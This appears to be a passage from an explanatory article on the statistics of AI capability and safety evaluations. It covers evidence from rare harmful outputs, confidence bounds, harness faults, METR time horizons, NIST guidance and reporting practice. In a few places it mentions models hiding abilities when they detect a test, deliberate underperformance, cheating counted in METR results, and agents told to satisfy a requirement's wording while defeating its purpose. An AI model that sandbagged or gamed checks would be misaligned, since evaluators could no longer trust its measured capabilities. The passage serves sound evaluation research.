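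When harm is rare, a test will probably find no harmful answers at either rate. At 0.01%, the tester would expect 0.05 harmful answers in 520 prompts, so finding none is almost no evidence for one rate over the other. A single harmful answer is nearly twice as likely at the higher rate, so finding one is almost one bit of evidence for that rate.

The two results carry equal evidence at what Kaur calls the crossing rate. When the lower rate is half the higher one, it is approximately

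ln 2 ÷ n = 0.69 ÷ n

Suppose the results are used to compare a rate of harmful answers with half that rate. No harmful answers and one harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.133% for 520 prompts, or 0.0007% for 100,000 prompts. Above this crossing rate, getting no harmful answers is stronger evidence than getting one, and below it the reverse is true. At twice the crossing rate, 0.267% for 520 prompts, one harmful answer doesn't favor either rate. The higher rate predicts about 1.4 harmful answers and the lower about 0.7, and getting exactly one is equally likely under both.

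The result is correct, but it is easy to overstate. The comparison ignores direction, and in the first two rows both results are evidence for safety, with no harmful answers being the stronger evidence. With 520 prompts, no harmful answers is stronger evidence for safety than one harmful answer is for danger only when the higher of the two rates compared is between 0.133% and 0.267%. The result also depends on comparing a rate with half that rate. If the acceptable rate were 0.001% instead of 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 would favour the 1% rate by about 5.5 to 1.

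The same formula gives the number of prompts a model must pass without a failure. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs a result that favours the lower rate by 100 to 1. That takes 915 prompts without a failure when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. Comparing two models takes more prompts than testing one. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

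### Why one reproduced success still defeats "cannot"

When the claim is that a model cannot produce some output at all, one success matters far more than failure on every prompt. A model that can produce the output might do so only once in 100,000 attempts. That model would fail all 520 prompts 99.5% of the time, and an incapable model would fail them every time, so failing all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.995 for capable versus incapable.

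For a success that testers have reproduced, Kaur gives the likelihood ratio as 1 ÷ ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report a success from an incapable model, for example because of a faulty scorer. If ε is 1%, the ratio is 100, or 6.64 bits. That looks about 18 times as strong as the 0.375 bits from a set of results with no successes, calculated for a success rate of 0.1%. Kaur rejects the comparison because the first figure is about whether the model can ever do something and the second is about how often it does.

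The ratio of 100 assumes that a capable model was certain to succeed. If it instead succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, its chance of at least one success in 520 attempts is about 5%, and the ratio is only about 5. The less often a capable model succeeds, the more carefully testers have to rule out false successes before a single success is strong evidence. If they check the task, the scoring and the conditions so thoroughly that ε is practically zero, the ratio grows without limit and the success refutes the claim outright.

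A failure to bring out an ability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the procedure would usually have succeeded if the ability were there. In Kaur's example, a campaign by skilled attackers elicits harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then favours the safe hypothesis by 9 to 1, or 3.17 bits. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that if the harmful-output rates being compared were 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, one failure would provide only 0.58 bits, and if it succeeded equally often against both kinds, a failure would provide no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates of how well real campaigns perform.

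An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has made one attempt, not 100. A second attempt counts only if someone, ideally a different person, starts again with nothing carried over. To find out how often the campaign exposes a model that has the ability, testers need a positive control, which is a model already known to have it. Even that rate will be too high if the model under test hides its abilities when it detects a test, because the rate was measured on a model that doesn't hide them.

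## Reporting the result and its limits

Someone who reads only that "the success rate is at least 97.0%, with 95% confidence" can't tell which tasks the model solved, which version of the model the testers used, or whether they ran the test once or fifty times. An evaluation report supports a capability claim only if an outsider can work out from it what the testers did and what they concluded.

| What to state | What goes wrong without it |
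|---|---|
| The claim in its exact form | Readers turn "did it once" into "does it reliably" |
| The task family, and how the testers sampled it | Readers apply the result to tasks the test didn't cover |
| Model version, provider and settings | Nobody can repeat the test |
| The harness | Readers credit or blame the model for what the software did |
| Elicitation effort | Readers can't tell the model's limit from the testers' limit |
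| Number of tasks, attempts and exclusions | One success in 50 attempts looks like one in one |
| The bound, its direction and its method | Readers compare numbers that mean different things |
| Rival explanations, tested and untested | Readers assume the testers ruled out everything |
| A result that would change the conclusion | Defenders can explain away any later failure |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all the settings. The provider matters because two companies can offer the same model but let it read different amounts of text or store its numbers with different precision, which may change its abilities.

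A fault in the harness can produce a convincing but false result. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, studied programs that check whether an AI agent has really finished its work. In one experiment they gave the same tasks to agents from four providers. Three agents finished every task on the first attempt, and the fourth failed them all. The testers hadn't given the fourth agent permission to write files, and it saved its work in a folder the checking program didn't read. In the final run, all four agents finished all four tasks on the first attempt.

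Testers also need to say how they chose their prompts and settings, and which tasks they used to do so. The Network calls tuning a prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the reported result. The smaller final set supports a weaker claim, and the report should show this. If testers keep 25 of a benchmark's 100 tasks for the final run, a perfect score supports a success rate of at least 88.7%, compared with at least 97.0% for a perfect score on all 100.

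The number of attempts can change what a rate means. When a checking program rejects an agent's work, the agent usually tries again. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if a program wrongly accepts bad work with probability α on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in m bad attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

if its errors are independent. For an α of 1.8%, that is 16.6% over ten attempts. Two companies could report the same α and get very different results because one allows ten attempts and the other allows one.

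Exclusions can be just as misleading. In an earlier round of the same project, 84 of 233 test items dropped out of the calculation because the checking programs reported that they couldn't run. The error rate on the remaining items looked perfect only because the difficult cases had been excluded.

### Lower bounds for usefulness, upper bounds for danger

Suppose a model finds the security flaw in 30 of 100 randomly chosen programs. A software company that wants to check its own code with the model needs a lower bound, because it needs to know how little help it might get. By the exact method, with 95% confidence, the model finds the flaw in at least 22% of such programs. A regulator who worries that criminals will use the model needs an upper bound, and the same method gives 39%. The lower bound isn't enough for the regulator because it doesn't rule out a rate of 90%.

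The unrounded bounds are about 22.5% and 38.4%. Careful researchers round a lower bound down and an upper bound up, so that rounding never makes the claim stronger than the data support.

The two readers also need different tests. The company should use the prompts and tools that its staff will use, because weeks of expert prompt-tuning could produce a score that the staff never reach. It also needs to rule out leaked answers, cheating and human help, which could make its lower bound too high. The regulator needs the testers' best effort, since weak elicitation makes an upper bound too low. It also needs to rule out broken tasks, a restrictive harness and deliberate underperformance by the model, which could have the same effect.

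### A bound that moved from 1.4% to 1.8%

Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted to know how often their checking programs accept bad work. They took correct pieces of work and changed them, making 209 versions that were wrong and 62 that were still correct. The programs accepted none of the 209 wrong versions. For zero events in n trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

z² ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96

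An earlier version of the paper used n = 271, the total number of altered versions, and reported an upper bound of 1.4%. A program can wrongly accept only incorrect versions, so the 62 correct ones don't belong in the calculation. An outside reviewer found the mistake, and the corrected bound, with n = 209, is 1.8%.

The method used to calculate a bound matters as much as the denominator. The exact one-sided bound for 0 out of 209 happens to be 1.4%, the same figure that Bhardwaj and colleagues withdrew. A reader who saw only "at most 1.4%" couldn't tell whether it was a correct exact one-sided bound or an incorrect bound from the other method.

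The corrected number still combines two different tests. Simple editing programs made 171 of the wrong versions, for example by emptying a file. AI agents wrote the other 38, with instructions to satisfy the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. The separate upper bounds are 2.2% and 9.2%, respectively, and Bhardwaj and colleagues treat these as their main figures. They had no correct versions in the second group, so they report its rate of wrongly rejected work as "not measured" rather than zero.

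### What the 95% leaves out

A 95% confidence bound accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers drew. The calculation relies on everything else being right, including the scoring, the sampling method, and the similarity between the tested tasks and the ones the claim is about.

Bhardwaj and colleagues showed how much a statistical bound can leave out. Their checking programs had a perfect record partly because the team had already used the same kinds of tests to find and repair 47 defects. The team then left the programs unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which removed a document's content but kept its structure. One program accepted a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings with nothing under them. After the team removed seven items that the new test had wrongly labelled as bad, the programs had accepted 14 of the remaining 60, or 23.3%. The 1.8% bound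 was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the old kinds of damage.

Testers therefore have to report their doubts about rival explanations separately, and they could do so as a probability, a range or a list.

A probability, such as "we think there is a 10% chance that leaked answers inflated this score", would help someone weighing gains against losses. But it is a judgment, and another tester might say 40%. Printed next to a 95% bound, it looks as if it came from the data too. Multiplying the 95% by the 90% chance of no inflation, to report a single confidence of 85.5%, would be worse, because readers could no longer replace the tester's judgment with their own.

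A range shows how far the result would move if the rival explanation were true. Suppose a model solved 100 of 100 tasks, and up to ten of them may have leaked. Dropping those ten leaves 90 out of 90, and the lower bound on its success rate falls only from 97.0% to 96.7%. If 80 tasks may have leaked, dropping them lowers the bound to 86.1%. METR similarly published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of counting cheating. Testers can give a range only if they can tell which results the rival explanation would affect.

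A list is the honest way to report the remaining limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues say the biggest threat to their result is that the same people wrote the checking programs and the tests, so both could miss a defect that nobody on the team imagined. They say they can't put a bound on this risk from the inside. Two commercial AI agents that audited the code for them found a type of defect that the team's tests could not have produced. This proved that the threat was real but didn't show how many more such defects remained.

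Readers skip long lists. Testers can make a list useful by starting with the explanations that could change the conclusion most, and by saying how they tested each one or why they didn't. The best report gives a range where testers can calculate one and a list for the rest. If testers want to give a probability, they should label it as their opinion and keep it out of the confidence bound.

### "At least 16 hours"

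On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method, which is to run a model six times on each of over a hundred tasks and fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a skilled person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

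The "at least" in "at least 16 hours" reflects a limit of METR's test set, which has few tasks longer than that. When METR added the model, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 16 hours is not a lower confidence bound, since the lower end of the interval is 8.5 hours. A company that plans to rely on the model should look at the 8.5 hours, and remember that the model would fail half the time on tasks of that length. A regulator who needs an upper bound shouldn't rely on the interval's upper end of 55 hours, because the set has hardly any tasks that long to test whether the model would fail.

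The number is also easy to misread in other ways, and METR answers several of the misreadings:

- It doesn't cover all work. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found very different time horizons in other fields.
- It doesn't match the working day of an experienced employee. The people who set the times were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day.
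- It doesn't carry over to messy work. The tasks have clear goals that a program can score, and agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

METR doesn't publish a time horizon at 99% reliability. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR keeps a dated log of changes, including a March 2026 correction of a mistake that had affected its measurements, so readers can check which version of a number they have.

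### Solved every time, or at least once

A 50% success rate might mean that a model solves half the tasks every time or every task half the time. METR's results fall between the two. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

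The average doesn't show this difference, but a report can show it by also giving the share of tasks the model solved on every attempt and the share it solved at least once. The table compares two imaginary models.

| Measure | Solves half the tasks every time | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved on all 4 attempts | 50% | 6.25% |
| Tasks solved on at least 1 of 4 | 50% | 93.75% |
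| Tasks solved on all 10 attempts | 50% | 0.1% |
| Tasks solved on at least 1 of 10 | 50% | 99.9% |

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps for things like email and payments, with and without four everyday hazards. For example, a message from a friend might ask the agent to change something the user had decided, or an app might return an error that didn't show whether a payment had gone through. The average success rate fell from 69.5% without the hazards to 31.3% with all four, and they report their results as a range between these two numbers.

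With the hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 92.5% to 29.5%, and the model became less consistent. Over four attempts, it solved 44.0% of the tasks at least once but only about 17% every time. The gap between those two shares was 27 percentage points, up from 9 without the hazards. Three of the 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra, had only one attempt per task because of the cost, so the results don't show how consistent they are.

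The relevant end of the band depends on the use. The 17% is the relevant figure for a customer who needs a payment to go through correctly every time. Someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying needs the 44%, and should expect it to rise with more attempts. Neither end is a confidence bound. A model with an 84% chance of solving a task will succeed on all four attempts about half the time, so it would sometimes fail some of the tasks it solved four times out of four.

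### The Evaluation Card

Jo and Wilson, who argue that a score measures a capability only under some theory of how ability produces answers, propose that testers record their theory on an Evaluation Card with four entries:

1. Meaning of capability. The testers say what a higher score should mean. It could be a larger share of right answers, a higher ability after allowing for the difficulty of the questions, or mastery of particular skills. Scores with different meanings aren't comparable.
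2. Task or domain structure. The testers say whether the questions draw on several distinct skills, and which questions need which. A single average may hide a weak skill, but a list of skills that doesn't fit the questions will also mislead.
3. Sources of systematic variation. The testers say which influences on the score they averaged over and which they held fixed. In their own study, Jo and Wilson averaged over rewordings of each question. They held the settings fixed, took one answer instead of the best of several, and gave the models no long earlier conversation.
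4. Robustness checks. Where they can, the testers analyse the results again under another plausible theory, report any differences and suggest explanations.

A card for the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark gave to Llama3.1-8B might record that a higher score means a larger share of correct answers, that all sums count equally, and that the wording was fixed. A robustness check could separately score the sums that need a carry.

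The fourth entry can take a lot of work. Item response theory requires estimates of how hard each question is, and the skill models require someone to decide in advance which skills each question tests. The card also has no entries for the model version, the direction of the bound, or rival explanations such as contamination. It describes what a score is supposed to measure, so it belongs in a full report but can't replace one.

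### What benchmarks report and what official guidance asks

Most papers on benchmarks run no statistical test, so they report scores without even the part of the uncertainty that is easy to calculate. Jo and Wilson add that most evaluations don't attempt to measure the full range of uncertainty, including the effects of wording, context and settings.

Official bodies began to address this in 2026. In January the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge". The draft is voluntary, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

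Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes two numbers that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of questions they represent. Rerunning the same questions measures benchmark accuracy more precisely but adds little information about generalized accuracy. According to a summary by Future Ethics, NIST found that when evaluators do report confidence intervals, they often use a method that doesn't match the number they are estimating.

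NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that separates differences between questions from an AI model's inconsistency on the same question. NIST tried the method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, and reports that it can measure uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. This advantage depends on choosing a suitable regression model, so the report has to state that assumption too.

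The Network's guide of July 2026 builds on the NIST draft. It calls for standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals with every result, and for full logs of what the model received and produced. It recommends choosing the statistic to fit the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. The guide describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that testers write and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model. That would stop them from choosing the claim or the direction of the bound after seeing the results.

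However, the Network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation in it and still write a conclusion that the results don't support.

### One result, written twice

Suppose a company tests a model on 100 invoices, and the model enters 98 of them correctly in the accounts. The company might announce:

> Our tests prove that the model can do bookkeeping with 98% accuracy.

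A test of one task can't establish an ability to do bookkeeping in general, 98% is the score in this sample, and no sample can prove the exact rate. The same result supports this statement:

> Version 2.1 of the model entered 98 of 100 supplier invoices correctly, with one attempt at each. The testers drew the invoices at random from the 40,000 typed invoices that the company received last year, and excluded none. The model worked through the company's accounting software at default settings. Before the test, the testers tried six prompts on 30 other invoices and kept the best one. An accountant checked all 100 entries without seeing the model's explanations, and confirmed both failures, which involved foreign currencies. With 95% confidence, the model's success rate on invoices like these is at least 93.8% (exact one-sided method). The company has never published the invoices, so the model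 is unlikely to have seen them in training. The testers didn't try handwritten invoices, later versions of the model, or invoices that someone had altered to deceive it. The company will withdraw the claim if the model enters 11 or more of another 100 invoices drawn in the same way incorrectly, because a model with a success rate of 93.8% would do that less than 5% of the time.

A company that needs at least 99% accuracy can see from the second version that the test was too small to show this. Even a perfect score on 100 invoices would have supported only a claim of at least 97.0%.
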